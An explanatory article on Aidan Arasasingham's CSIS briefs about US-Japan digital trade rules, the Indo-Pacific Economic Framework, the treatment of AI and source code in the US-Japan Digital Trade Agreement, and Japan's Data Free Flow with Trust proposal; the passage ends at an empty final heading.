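# Aidan Arasasingham on US-Japan Cooperation in AI and Emerging Technology

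## What has Aidan Arasasingham written about the United States, Japan and technology?

Aidan Arasasingham is a former research associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2022 and 2023, Arasasingham wrote there, mostly with colleagues, about digital trade rules in the Indo-Pacific, which are treaty commitments on data, software and online services that cross borders. These writings discuss Japan as a close US partner and as the sponsor of a proposal on international data flows. They give less attention to AI, which they treat as one part of digital trade, and none of them is devoted to US-Japan cooperation on AI.

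Arasasingham worked in the CSIS Economics Program, first as program coordinator and research assistant (the title in April and May 2022) and by January 2023 as research associate. CSIS now files that program under its former programs, and its website lists Arasasingham as former staff. The works, in order, are these:

- April 2022: CSIS's *Regional Perspectives on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, with Matthew P. Goodman, then the center's senior vice president for economics. Its subject is what governments in the region thought of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF), a US plan for regional economic rules without tariff cuts.
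- April 2022: The Diplomat's *Regional Partners Seek Clarity on Biden’s Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* (2022), a magazine summary of that brief by its co-authors.
- May 2022: CSIS's *Unpacking the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch*, with Emily Benson, Goodman and William A. Reinsch, on the launch of IPEF in Tokyo on May 23. Reinsch ran a shorter version by Arasasingham and Benson, CSIS's *Quick Take on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch* (2022), as a column the following week.
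- June 2022: an article for East Asia Forum, a website on Asian policy.
- January 26, 2023: CSIS's *Domestic Perspectives on IPEF’s Digital Economy Component*, with Benson, Goodman and Reinsch, on what US businesses, labor unions and members of Congress wanted from IPEF's digital rules.
- April 13, 2023: CSIS's *Operationalizing Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT)*, with Goodman, on how Japan could put into practice its 2019 proposal to let data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

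Both briefs on IPEF mention AI. In April 2022, Goodman and Arasasingham named it in passing, along with competition and talent, as an emerging issue that a new digital agreement could address. In the January 2023 brief, Arasasingham and his three co-authors recommended that the United States and its Indo-Pacific partners develop common approaches to the responsible use of AI, software that manages workers by algorithm, and the collection of biometric data. The launch analysis and the April 2023 brief do not mention AI, although the data rules they discuss also affect companies that train AI models.

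### Authorship and funding

Joint authorship makes it hard to isolate Arasasingham's own opinions. In the 2022 column, CSIS's Reinsch credited the launch analysis primarily to Arasasingham and Benson. The 2023 briefs list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who led the work. Those briefs also make recommendations in the name of the CSIS programs involved, although CSIS itself takes no policy positions and attributes all views to the authors. The launch analysis records a split between the co-authors' programs over whether digital trade should have its own track in the negotiations. Most of the positions below are therefore those of a group that included Arasasingham.

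All three briefs disclose support from the Japanese government. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), a government body, funded the ones from April 2022 and April 2023, and the Embassy of Japan in Washington supported the one from January 2023. The funding matters most for the April 2023 brief, because a Japanese agency paid for advice on how to advance a Japanese proposal. In that brief, Arasasingham and Goodman criticized the proposal, chiefly for leaving the word "trust" vague, but assumed that it deserved to succeed.

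### Four ideas behind digital trade rules

A cross-border data flow is the transfer of data from a computer in one country to a computer in another. It happens when someone orders from a foreign online shop or when a factory uploads machine readings to a head office abroad. Arasasingham and Goodman note in the April 2023 CSIS brief that few globally agreed rules govern these transfers. Companies instead face a mix of national laws, trade agreements and statements of principle that countries apply unevenly.

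Data localization laws require companies to store or process data in the country where they collected it. Governments may want this to give their own police and regulators access to the data or to keep foreign ones from getting it. Companies may have to pay for servers in every market. According to the January 2023 CSIS brief, the number of localization measures nearly doubled worldwide between 2017 and 2021. The brief also cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, that a country's gross trade output falls by 7 percent within five years when its score for restricting data rises by one percentage point. Arasasingham and colleagues do not explain how the foundation measured restrictiveness, so the size of the effect deserves some caution.

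Rules on either subject can be binding or voluntary. A government that accepts a binding rule breaks a treaty if it later passes a conflicting law. Voluntary rules, known as soft law, consist of guidelines and commitments that carry no legal penalty. The privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, are soft law. Many national privacy laws build on them, but a country that departs from them breaks no legal obligation. Binding rules give companies more certainty but leave legislatures less freedom to change course, and people whom Arasasingham and colleagues interviewed about IPEF disagreed over this trade-off.

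The last distinction is between harmonization, which makes different countries' laws the same, and interoperability, which lets countries keep different rules but accept compliance with one another's. If one country has a single privacy statute for all companies and another has separate laws for hospitals, banks and schools, harmonization would require at least one of them to rewrite its laws. Under interoperability, the two governments could agree that a company with a recognized privacy certificate meets the standard for data transfers in both countries. In April 2023 Arasasingham and Goodman called making data regulations uniform across borders "an impossible task" and favored interoperability. The earlier works use these terms more loosely. For instance, the May 2022 CSIS analysis describes a possible digital agreement among advanced economies as one that "harmonizes digital norms and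 standards."

### The US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement

The United States and Japan had binding rules on most of these matters before Arasasingham's first brief on IPEF appeared. US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer and Japan's ambassador Shinsuke Sugiyama signed the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement (USJDTA) on October 7, 2019, according to USTR's *U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement Text*. It took effect on January 1, 2020, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement between the United States of America and Japan Concerning Digital Trade* (2020). On the US side it was an executive agreement, which the administration did not present to Congress.

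All three briefs refer to it as a model. In April 2022 Goodman and Arasasingham listed it among existing agreements that IPEF's digital rules could follow. The January 2023 brief recommends aiming for free data flows in line with it and the US agreement with Mexico and Canada. In April 2023 Arasasingham and Goodman described such bilateral agreements as relatively "low-hanging fruit" for Japan.

The full text of the *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019) is available in "The World and Japan" Database. The agreement's 22 articles also cover customs duties, electronic signatures, spam, encryption and the liability of online platforms. Three of its rules matter most for AI.

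Article 11 bars both governments from prohibiting or restricting the electronic transfer of information across borders, including personal information, when the transfer is part of the business of a "covered person." That term includes people and companies from the other country, and local companies that its investors own or control. A government may still restrict transfers if this is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, provided the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protectionism, or go further than the objective requires. Under a footnote, a measure fails this test if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, in a way that worsens a covered person's competitive position.

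Under Article 12, neither government may require a covered person to use or place computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Unlike Article 11, Article 12 has no public-policy exception of its own. *US and Japan Sign Digital Trade Agreement* (2019), by attorneys in Japan at the law firm Baker McKenzie, interprets this rule and the one on transfers together as an attempt to create a shared digital ecosystem. Article 13 covers financial companies, which may keep their servers abroad so long as financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the data. If that access fails, the regulator must, as far as practicable, give the company a reasonable chance to restore it before ordering the company to move its servers to the regulator's country.

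Article 17 covers source code (the instructions programmers write) and algorithms, which the agreement defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result." Neither government may demand access to the source code of software owned by a person of the other country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. USTR summarizes this as protection against "forced disclosure." The article's second paragraph narrows the protection considerably by allowing a regulator or court to order a company to preserve its code or algorithm and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if safeguards prevent unauthorized disclosure.

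Wider exceptions also apply. The agreement does not cover government procurement, services that a government supplies in the exercise of its authority, or (apart from an article on open government data) information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. It borrows general exceptions from the World Trade Organization's services treaty, including for measures necessary to protect public morals, human health or individuals' privacy. Financial regulators may act for prudential reasons, such as protecting depositors. The security exception is the broadest, because each government may apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves the judgment largely to the government that invokes it.

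Article 15 of the USJDTA aims for interoperability between the two countries' privacy systems. Each country must have a legal framework that protects personal information, but a footnote allows this to be a comprehensive privacy law, a set of laws for particular sectors, or laws that enforce companies' own voluntary promises. The United States could therefore sign without a comprehensive federal privacy law, which it still lacked when Arasasingham and colleagues wrote in 2023. The article also encourages but does not require both governments to develop mechanisms that connect their different systems, using the word "should" rather than "shall." Arasasingham and Goodman wrote in April 2023 that Japan had "infused" its Data Free Flow with Trust proposal into the USJDTA. The agreement does not contain the phrase "Data Free Flow with Trust," but it combines free transfers with a duty to protect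 personal information, which corresponds to the proposal.

### An illustration: who may see the algorithm?

This hypothetical example is not from Arasasingham's work. A Japanese-owned software company in Osaka has developed a program that decides which online shoppers get discounts. The company trained the program's AI model on the purchase records of American and Japanese customers, and it keeps those records on servers in the United States.

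The company's engineers in Osaka want to copy the American records to Japan. For the US government, the company is a person of the other country, so Article 11 applies and the government may block the transfer only under one of the exceptions. Article 12 also prevents it from requiring US servers as a condition of doing business. But Japan owes these obligations to American companies and to American-owned companies in Japan, so a wholly Japanese firm cannot rely on its own status if the Japanese government restricts the export of the Japanese records. If an American cloud provider runs the servers, the United States could perhaps object that the transfer is also part of the provider's business.

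Now a government asks to see the algorithm. The answer depends on which government it is and why it is asking.

| Request | Clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency requires every seller of such software to hand over its algorithm before sale | Article 17(1) | Prohibited, unless a general exception applies |
| A US regulator investigates a complaint that this program discriminates by race | Article 17(2) | Permitted, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure |
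| A US agency wants to buy the program and asks for the algorithm as a contract term | Article 2(2)(a) | Outside the agreement |
| The US government considers access necessary for its essential security interests | Article 4(b) | Permitted |
| A Japanese regulator demands the algorithm | Article 17(1), which protects only persons of the other country | No protection from the agreement; Japanese law decides |

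Articles 11 and 12 cover a Japanese company's American subsidiary, but Article 17 protects only software owned by a person of the other country. If the Osaka company had transferred the program to a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, the owner would be an American company, and on a plain reading Article 17's ban on disclosure demands would no longer apply in the United States.

It is also unclear how much of an AI system the word "algorithm" covers. The code used to train and run the model easily fits the definition. But the model's decisions depend largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which developers usually store in separate files. The agreement mentions neither weights nor training data. A US rule requiring sellers to submit their training records might therefore fall outside Article 17. If a rule required the weights, it would be unclear whether they are "expressed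 in" source code.

If the United States broke one of these rules, neither the Osaka company nor the Japanese government could bring a case before a tribunal under the agreement. The USJDTA is binding, but it has no procedure for settling disputes. Japan could protest, seek an amendment, or terminate the agreement on four months' notice.

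## What did the research on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework find about AI and data rules?

In interviews for their January 2023 brief, Arasasingham and three colleagues found that American business groups and labor unions disagreed about data rules but shared a concern about AI. Nine months later, the US government withdrew its support for the main data rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the US Trade Representative afterwards cited AI as one reason.

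### A framework without tariff cuts

President Joe Biden proposed IPEF in October 2021 to restore an American economic role in the region. Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among 12 Pacific Rim countries, in January 2017. The other 11, including Japan, later concluded a successor agreement, the CPTPP.

IPEF has 14 members: the United States, Australia, Brunei, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Together they produce nearly 40 percent of the world's GDP, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The framework's four "pillars" cover trade, supply chains, clean energy and infrastructure, and taxation and corruption. A country could choose its pillars but had to accept every topic within them. India stayed out of the trade pillar, according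 to *IPEF Supply Chain Agreement to Enter into Force Feb. 24*, a notice from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That pillar contained the digital rules, along with labor, the environment, agriculture and other topics.

In most trade negotiations, a government accepts another country's standards in return for easier access to that country's market. IPEF offered no such access. The Biden administration could not get trade deals through Congress, according to *Is the US really committed to its new Indo-Pacific economic initiative?*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist. US Trade Representative Katherine Tai argued that tariff deals were old-fashioned. The administration planned IPEF as one or more executive agreements, which need no vote in Congress.

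### What governments in the region wanted

Between January and March 2022, Goodman and Arasasingham interviewed representatives of more than a dozen Indo-Pacific embassies in Washington and consulted officials in the region's capitals and the US government. In their April 2022 CSIS brief, they reported that all the governments welcomed IPEF, but many considered it second best to a US return to the TPP's successor, the CPTPP. This view was especially common among CPTPP members, which include Japan, though they did not attribute it to any government by name. They listed Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea as advanced economies for which digital rules were a strong reason to join IPEF.

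Developing countries in South and Southeast Asia were much warier of the digital rules. One official said their country's digital economy was still very small and its government had little capacity to take on more commitments. Others feared that promising free cross-border data flows or banning data localization would conflict with their own laws. Several were more open to nonbinding principles if the United States offered training and investment in return. So the rules that Japan and the United States had already accepted in the USJDTA gave some other prospective members a reason to stay out of the trade pillar.

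Goodman and Arasasingham made five recommendations. The United States should offer incentives in place of tariff cuts, such as finance for infrastructure and clean energy, and coordinate them with Japan and Australia. It should invite a wide range of countries and let them shape the agenda. It should give digital rules their own pillar and lead those negotiations with partners such as Japan and Singapore. The administration should seek support in Congress, because the region's governments remembered the TPP and doubted that IPEF would outlast an election. Finally, a single senior official should run the effort.

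They also wrote that IPEF would be a failure if it did not attract at least two or three of Southeast Asia's larger emerging economies, by which they meant Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. All five came to the launch in May. In the CSIS launch analysis, Arasasingham and three colleagues counted this as a success but said the administration had chosen weaker language to attract more participants. The White House fact sheet did not mention negotiations, and the countries had committed only to a first round of discussions.

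In their June article for East Asia Forum, *The IPEF gains momentum but lacks market access*, Arasasingham and Benson (2022) credited the turnout to the framework's low barriers to entry. They argued that without access to the American market, partners lost a significant incentive to accept high US standards, and that without enforcement, the United States would find it hard to secure its own interests. Avoiding Congress spared the administration a fight over ratification, but it also signaled to other governments that they should expect no significant American concessions.

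The launch analysis explains the split within CSIS over whether digital rules should have their own pillar. Arasasingham's program argued that a separate pillar would let advanced economies reach a digital agreement early, without waiting for countries that found the standards too demanding. The Scholl Chair in International Business, where Benson and Reinsch worked, replied that digital rules were one of the few things drawing advanced economies to the trade pillar, so removing them would weaken the rest of it. The administration kept digital rules in the trade pillar for much the same reason.

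### What American business, labor and Congress wanted

The January 2023 CSIS brief covers opinion inside the United States. Between October 2022 and January 2023, Arasasingham, Benson, Goodman and Reinsch interviewed representatives of more than three dozen businesses, trade associations, unions, civil society groups and congressional offices. (The brief's summary gives the number as "nearly three dozen.") They quoted interviewees without naming them. They did not draw a random sample or report how many interviewees came from each group, so readers cannot convert a phrase such as "nearly all stakeholders" into a percentage. The interviews are good evidence of which arguments people were making, but weaker evidence of how many people held each view.

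The authors arranged their findings under five themes:

- Digital rules were a significant priority, although many members of Congress and their staff paid them little attention.
- No existing agreement satisfied everyone. Business and many in Congress wanted to build on the USJDTA and the US agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA), while unions were more skeptical of both.
- The central rules on data had become contentious.
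- Newer subjects, including AI, cybersecurity and digital skills, offered common ground.
- The United States needed to settle its own digital laws, above all on privacy, to be credible abroad.

The third and fourth themes matter most for AI, and the positions behind them were roughly these:

| Issue | Business | Labor unions and consumer advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows | Protect them with strong rules | No objection in principle, but Congress must remain free to restrict them |
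| Data localization | Prohibit it | Keep it available to US regulators |
| Government demands for source code or algorithms | Prohibit them | Keep them available to US regulators |
| AI | Principles that allow responsible growth, as an alternative to Chinese and European rules | Concern about AI in hiring, firing and managing workers |

One labor federation official saw "lots of benefits to open flows" but thought the United States had failed to regulate the digital economy adequately, particularly on privacy. The official saw the dispute as one over "policy space," the freedom of lawmakers to pass new rules without breaking a treaty. Unions called this the "right to regulate." They thought the USMCA and the USJDTA limited Congress's ability to regulate by combining sweeping prohibitions with a few narrow exceptions. Some also feared that free data flows would help companies move call center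 and platform jobs to countries with low labor standards.

Members of Congress did not divide clearly between the two sides. Senators Ron Wyden and Bob Menendez and Representative Suzan DelBene, all Democrats, had called for strong digital rules in IPEF. Several House staffers told the authors that constituents rarely raised the subject.

Arasasingham and colleagues reported that nearly everyone they consulted was concerned about AI. A union official cited Amazon's use of AI "to hire and fire workers" and wanted IPEF to address such practices, either in its digital chapter or through a cross-reference to another chapter. The researchers addressed this in their fourth recommendation, which covered responsible AI, workplace algorithms and biometric data. They wanted the United States to involve both domestic groups and Indo-Pacific partners. They reasoned that these technologies had emerged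 since the USMCA and the USJDTA and could threaten national security and civil liberties if companies or governments used them irresponsibly.

The recommendation covers the right subjects but omits most of what a negotiator would need. The authors did not propose any text, choose between binding and voluntary rules, or explain what an employer would have to disclose about its software. They gave more detail on the conditions for an agreement, recommending that Congress aim to pass a comprehensive privacy law that session, while IPEF talks continued, and that the administration submit IPEF for congressional approval. Their plan for a durable agreement therefore depended partly on the privacy law, yet they expected that legislation to settle the domestic disputes over digital regulation would probably not emerge "for some time."

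### How much do data restrictions cost?

The brief supports the business case with two figures from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and it slightly misreports both. It says that data localization measures nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021, which understates the trend. According to ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), the number of countries with such measures nearly doubled, from 35 to 62, while the number of measures more than doubled, from 67 to 144.

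The other slip, the phrase "percentage point," is more serious. ITIF estimated a 7 percent loss in trade output for a rise of one full point on an index built from OECD data on market regulation, which is a large change. China, which ITIF ranks as the world's most restrictive country, added eight localization measures between 2013 and 2018, and its score rose by 0.25 points, according to ITIF's *Restrictions on International Data Flows Have Doubled in Four Years* (2021). ITIF estimated that China's restrictions had cut its trade output by 1.7 percent. A reader who took "percentage point" literally would greatly overestimate how much a modest new restriction reduces trade output.

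The figure also comes from a statistical model by an organization that campaigns against data localization. The OECD's *Economic implications of data regulation* considers the benefits of regulation as well as its costs, since people may trade more when they trust that the law protects their data. It estimates that global GDP would fall by 4.5 percent and exports by 8.5 percent if every country fully restricted its data flows, while open regimes with safeguards could raise global GDP by 1.7 percent. These estimates are not directly comparable with ITIF's, but they give some support to both sides of the American dispute, since closing borders to data is expensive and privacy protection can have economic value.

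### The United States changes its position

The administration was already moving away from the USJDTA model when the brief appeared. In February 2023 it gave IPEF partners a first draft of the digital text that left out the usual ban on demands for source code, according to Consumer Reports' *Joint letter on right to repair and the IPEF* (2023). The letter's signatories welcomed the omission because they feared such a ban would block laws that help people repair their own devices.

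Other critics focused on AI. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren and six colleagues warned Tai that IPEF's digital rules could limit the government's ability to regulate it, according to her office's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules* (2023). In May, civil rights and consumer groups wrote to Biden about discrimination built into digital systems. The Center for Digital Democracy published their letter as *Groups ask White House to not undermine ability to protect civil rights* (2023).

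In late October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for three proposals that the Trump administration had made in 2019 in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce. The proposals would have guaranteed free cross-border data flows, prohibited data localization, and barred governments from demanding to review source code (Lawder, 2023, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*, Reuters). USTR (2023) explained that many countries were reconsidering their approach to data and source code and that the United States wanted "enough policy space for those debates to unfold." Labor officials had made nearly the same argument to Arasasingham and colleagues.

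The change also put Washington at odds with Tokyo, since Japan was leading the WTO talks with Australia and Singapore. Wyden called it "a win for China." In CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, the trade specialist Meredith Broadbent described it as a setback for US economic interests. Broadbent also found it odd that, at a meeting of G7 trade ministers in Japan that same month, the United States endorsed a statement that opposed digital protectionism and criticized unjustified data localization. The administration was evidently still willing to support free data flows in a voluntary declaration, which would leave Congress free to legislate.

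IPEF's digital talks stalled too. On November 7, Warren and 11 other lawmakers thanked Biden for suspending work on parts of the digital text that could obstruct safeguards on AI, privacy and gig work, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023). The same day, business associations protested the WTO decision in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), arguing that the abandoned rules supported American innovation and that forced disclosure of source code helps hackers.

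Tai defended the decision at the Aspen Security Forum in December. In the forum's transcript, *Katherine Tai, 19th U.S. Trade Representative*, Tai explained that most US proposals at the WTO were unchanged, but those on data flows, data storage and source code no longer matched the debate at home. Monicken (2023), in *Tai*, reported for the newsletter Inside Trade that Tai called the release of "ChatGPT-4" a "wake-up call for many of us" and thought it would be "massive malpractice" to get ahead of that debate.

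### What became of IPEF

The members never completed the trade pillar. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *IPEF* attributes this to their divisions over data transfers, data localization and labor standards, and also mentions the lack of comprehensive federal legislation in the United States. Goodman and Arasasingham had identified the regional split in April 2022, before negotiations began. They also warned, correctly, that digital rules could get "bogged down" in the trade pillar. A separate pillar may not have saved the digital rules, however. Japan, Singapore and the United States might have finished sooner on their own, but the US government changed its position on the rules themselves, regardless of which pillar they were in.

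The other pillars did better. Inside Trade's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework news* reported that the supply chain agreement took effect on February 24, 2024 for the United States, Japan, Singapore, India and Fiji, and that enough members ratified the clean economy agreement for it to follow later that year. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, defended the agreements as intentionally different from older deals that traded market access for corporate profits. None of them included the binding data rules that business had wanted from the trade pillar.

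Trump, who had once promised to kill IPEF, returned to office in January 2025. That October, South Korea hosted an exercise under the supply chain agreement, while the US administration declined to discuss its role, Inside Trade reported. By May 2026 an Indian think tank, the Global Trade Research Initiative, judged that IPEF was losing relevance, according to KNN India's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Losing Relevance Under Trump's Trade Approach* (2026). Washington now negotiates mainly with one partner at a time, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* identifies economic security as the most novel emphasis of the new deals. In November 2026 Trump announced tariff terms for Thailand, an IPEF member, although the two countries had not yet signed the deal, according to International Business Times' *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm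 Deals* (2026). The United States is again bargaining over market access, which Arasasingham and Benson had found lacking in IPEF, though it now largely offers relief from its own tariffs.

### Could AI have carried an agreement?

Arasasingham and colleagues hoped that shared concern about AI and other new subjects would help the administration develop new kinds of digital rules. But their interviewees shared the concern more than they agreed on a policy. Businesses wanted principles that would let AI grow and offer an alternative to stricter rules elsewhere, while unions worried about how employers use it. For example, unions might welcome a rule that a human manager must review every dismissal recommended by software, but companies that bought the software to save managers' time might not.

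AI rules are also hard to separate from the data rules that divided the same groups. Suppose Congress wanted every seller of hiring software to submit its code for a discrimination test before sale. A source-code clause like the USJDTA's would generally prohibit requiring this for software owned by people in partner countries, and Congress would be unlikely to exempt foreign sellers from a test that American sellers had to pass. The clause does let regulators examine code in a specific investigation, but labor still had a strong case on this point. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and then nobody complains and no investigation begins.

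Its case for keeping data localization available was weaker. Storing applicants' records in the United States would not reveal why a program had rejected an applicant. A treaty ban on localization would also restrain foreign governments, which is why exporters wanted one. Some critics of the old rules accepted limits on governments. In a letter to the Biden administration published by the Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns (2024), they supported data flows and rules against "actual discrimination," but objected to treating a neutral law as a trade barrier merely because it affected large foreign companies more.

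Supporters of digital trade rules rejected Tai's case for delay. ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023) disputes the claim that the United States needed new domestic laws before it could negotiate. Barfield's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade* (2024) makes the same argument about AI. The argument has some merit, because negotiators can write exceptions for future laws. But in 2023 nobody knew what an American AI law would require, so nobody could be sure that an exception was wide enough. The administration was also planning an agreement that Congress would not vote on, which made it more reasonable to leave the question open.

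Negotiators could probably have agreed on a voluntary statement on AI. It would have suited the developing countries that preferred nonbinding principles, and it would not have constrained Congress. Binding rules would have had to specify who may inspect an algorithm and when, and business and labor disagreed about that as much as they did about data.

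## How did Arasasingham propose to make national data rules work together?

In their April 2023 CSIS brief, Arasasingham and Goodman advised Japan to leave national data laws as they were and find ways for governments to accept one another's safeguards. They wanted the Group of Seven (G7) advanced democracies, which Japan chaired that year, to endorse the plan, and a body such as the OECD to coordinate it. The G7 and the OECD did most of this within about a year. But governments still have not agreed on a definition of "trust," and few Japanese companies use the certification system that Arasasingham and Goodman recommended.

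### Three models that did not suit Japan

The brief compares the three largest digital powers. China was building a system "predicated on authoritarian control." The European Union relied on heavy regulation. The United States had neither a comprehensive federal privacy law nor a coherent strategy, so rapid innovation came with worries about privacy and fairness. Arasasingham and Goodman thought none of the three models was ideal for Japan and feared that the digital economy would split into blocs.

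The comparison takes up one paragraph, and its labels are open to dispute. CITP's *Can trade policy enable “Data Free Flow with Trust?”* (2023), from a British research center on trade policy, calls the European approach human-rights-centered, while Arasasingham and Goodman saw it as heavy regulation. They also left out Japan's own arrangements, which are a good example of what they recommended because they connect Japan's law to two very different regimes without copying either. Japan has agreements with the EU and the UK under which each side accepts the other's privacy protection as equivalent, and its Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) wants to extend them to universities and the public sector. With the United States, Japan relies on a system for certifying companies.

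### From a speech to a G7 program

Prime Minister Abe Shinzo proposed Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. The G20, which includes China, adopted the phrase at its Osaka summit later that year, though Arasasingham and Goodman name India as the notable exception. The Osaka declaration encourages countries to make their different legal frameworks interoperable but also calls for respecting domestic law, so governments could endorse it without changing their own laws.

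The G7 then tried to make the idea more specific. Its 2021 roadmap set out cooperation on data localization, regulation, government access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. According to the G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* (2023), the 2022 action plan added five kinds of work, including gathering evidence, promoting DFFT in digital trade, and looking for common ground between national rules. This was a program of research and discussion and did not oblige any government to let more data leave the country.

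Critics therefore complained that DFFT had little practical content. In July, ITIF's *How the G7 Can Use “Data Free Flow With Trust”* (2023) argued that leading digital countries still could not show what it meant in practice. Arasasingham and Goodman had conceded much of this in April, calling DFFT a "lofty concept" that Japan now had to make real.

### Trade rules or cooperation between regulators

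The Japanese government had identified two ways to make national data rules work together. One was to write free data flows into trade agreements such as the USJDTA and Japan's 2020 agreement with the UK. Arasasingham and Goodman thought this would work between like-minded partners but would be much harder among countries with different approaches. The work was also scattered across the WTO, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, with no organization in charge.

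They expected little American help with binding rules "for the foreseeable future" because they thought the White House would heed the labor opposition recorded in the January 2023 brief. The US reversal at the WTO six months later proved them right.

The regulatory track was more promising. It covered cooperation between regulators and developing software to help companies comply with several countries' rules. Arasasingham and Goodman ruled out harmonization because data laws reflect each country's culture, business conditions and legal precedents. But governments could recognize one another's protections based on shared principles, such as the OECD guidelines or a similar framework from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. This approach also suited Washington because it required no new treaty commitments.

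Interoperability is difficult because a government must still decide whether another country's data protection is good enough. The EU and the United States had twice agreed on arrangements for transatlantic data transfers, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and the EU's highest court struck down both. (The brief presents both as attempts to satisfy the EU's 2016 privacy law, but the court annulled Safe Harbor in 2015.) Arasasingham and Goodman treated this history as an obstacle to cooperation within the G7. It also shows a limit of interoperability, which allows laws to differ only above some common minimum. Despite the political agreements, the court did not think American protections met the European minimum.

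### How a company gets certified

The brief's main example of interoperability is the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which certifies companies' privacy practices. APEC ran the original version. In April 2022 the participating economies, including the United States and Japan, set up the Global CBPR Forum to open the system to economies outside APEC.

Suppose a hotel-booking company in Chicago has a subsidiary in Tokyo that collects Japanese guests' names, travel dates and payment details and sends them to Chicago. Japanese law restricts such transfers. Baker McKenzie's *Addition of Global CBPR System to the APPI Guidelines* (2026) explains that the subsidiary needs one of three legal grounds:

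- The guest consents, after learning which country will receive the data, how that country protects it and what the recipient will do to protect it.
- Japan's privacy regulator has recognized the destination's protection as adequate. It has done so for the UK and the European Economic Area but not for the United States.
- The recipient has safeguards that meet Japanese standards, which a suitable contract or a recognized certificate can establish.

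The Chicago company decides to get a certificate. Under the Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024), the process works as follows:

1. The company checks its privacy policies against the program's requirements and fills in a questionnaire.
2. An "accountability agent," an organization that the forum has approved to assess companies, reviews the answers and may ask for more documents. One such agent in the United States is the nonprofit behind BBB National Programs' *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR)*. The requirements are a minimum, and an agent may demand more.
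3. If the company passes, its name goes into a public directory, along with the scope of the certificate, its expiry date and a contact for complaints.
4. A guest who believes the company has misused personal data can complain to the company and then to the agent. If neither resolves the problem, a government privacy authority can investigate and take action under its own country's law.

The Tokyo subsidiary can now send guest records to Chicago without needing each guest's consent to the transfer. Neither country has had to rewrite its privacy law, and the subsidiary must still follow Japanese rules when it collects and uses the data. The certificate matters less for records going from Chicago to Tokyo, because the United States has no comparable general restriction on sending personal data to Japan.

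Privacy authorities in the two countries can ask each other for help with an investigation, but each decides whether to give it. The system also applies only to businesses. A certificate can assure Japanese guests that the company handles their data carefully, but it does not limit what American police or intelligence agencies may demand from the company.

### What governments may do with the data

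Arasasingham and Goodman's other model deals with that problem. In December 2022 the OECD's 38 members and the EU adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). Experts from 33 members and the EU had met 18 times to draft it. They looked for safeguards that members' laws already had in common and arrived at seven principles:

- **Legal basis:** the law sets out when and how the government may obtain data.
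- **Legitimate aims:** authorities seek data only for specified purposes, never to suppress dissent, and do not take more than the purpose justifies.
- **Approvals:** serious intrusions need stricter prior approval, for example from a judge.
- **Data handling:** only authorized staff may use the data, and they keep it no longer than the law allows.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out what the rules are.
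- **Oversight:** impartial bodies check that agencies comply.
- **Redress:** individuals can seek a remedy for violations.

A government that restricts data exports agrees to count it in a destination country's favor if that country uses these principles effectively. Arasasingham and Goodman thought the same method could help countries connect their rules on intellectual property and other subjects.

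The declaration is soft law, as Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023) notes, and each country interprets the principles under its own law. Because the drafters started from existing practice, members could sign without giving anyone new rights. The declaration leaves open what safeguards should apply to personal data that agencies buy commercially or that companies hand over voluntarily, though it acknowledges calls for more work on this. If the Chicago company sold guest records to a data broker and a government agency bought them, the principles would offer the guests little clear protection.

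The OECD declaration does help answer another objection to DFFT, that it neglects human rights and democracy. The G20 text refers to strengthening "consumer and business trust," as if privacy mattered mainly because it makes people willing to share data. On that view, a government could satisfy DFFT by reassuring people rather than protecting them. The declaration ties DFFT to democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and rejects unconstrained government access to data. But Arasasingham and Goodman valued it mainly as a way to increase data flows, and their brief does not develop the human rights argument.

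### What became of the five recommendations

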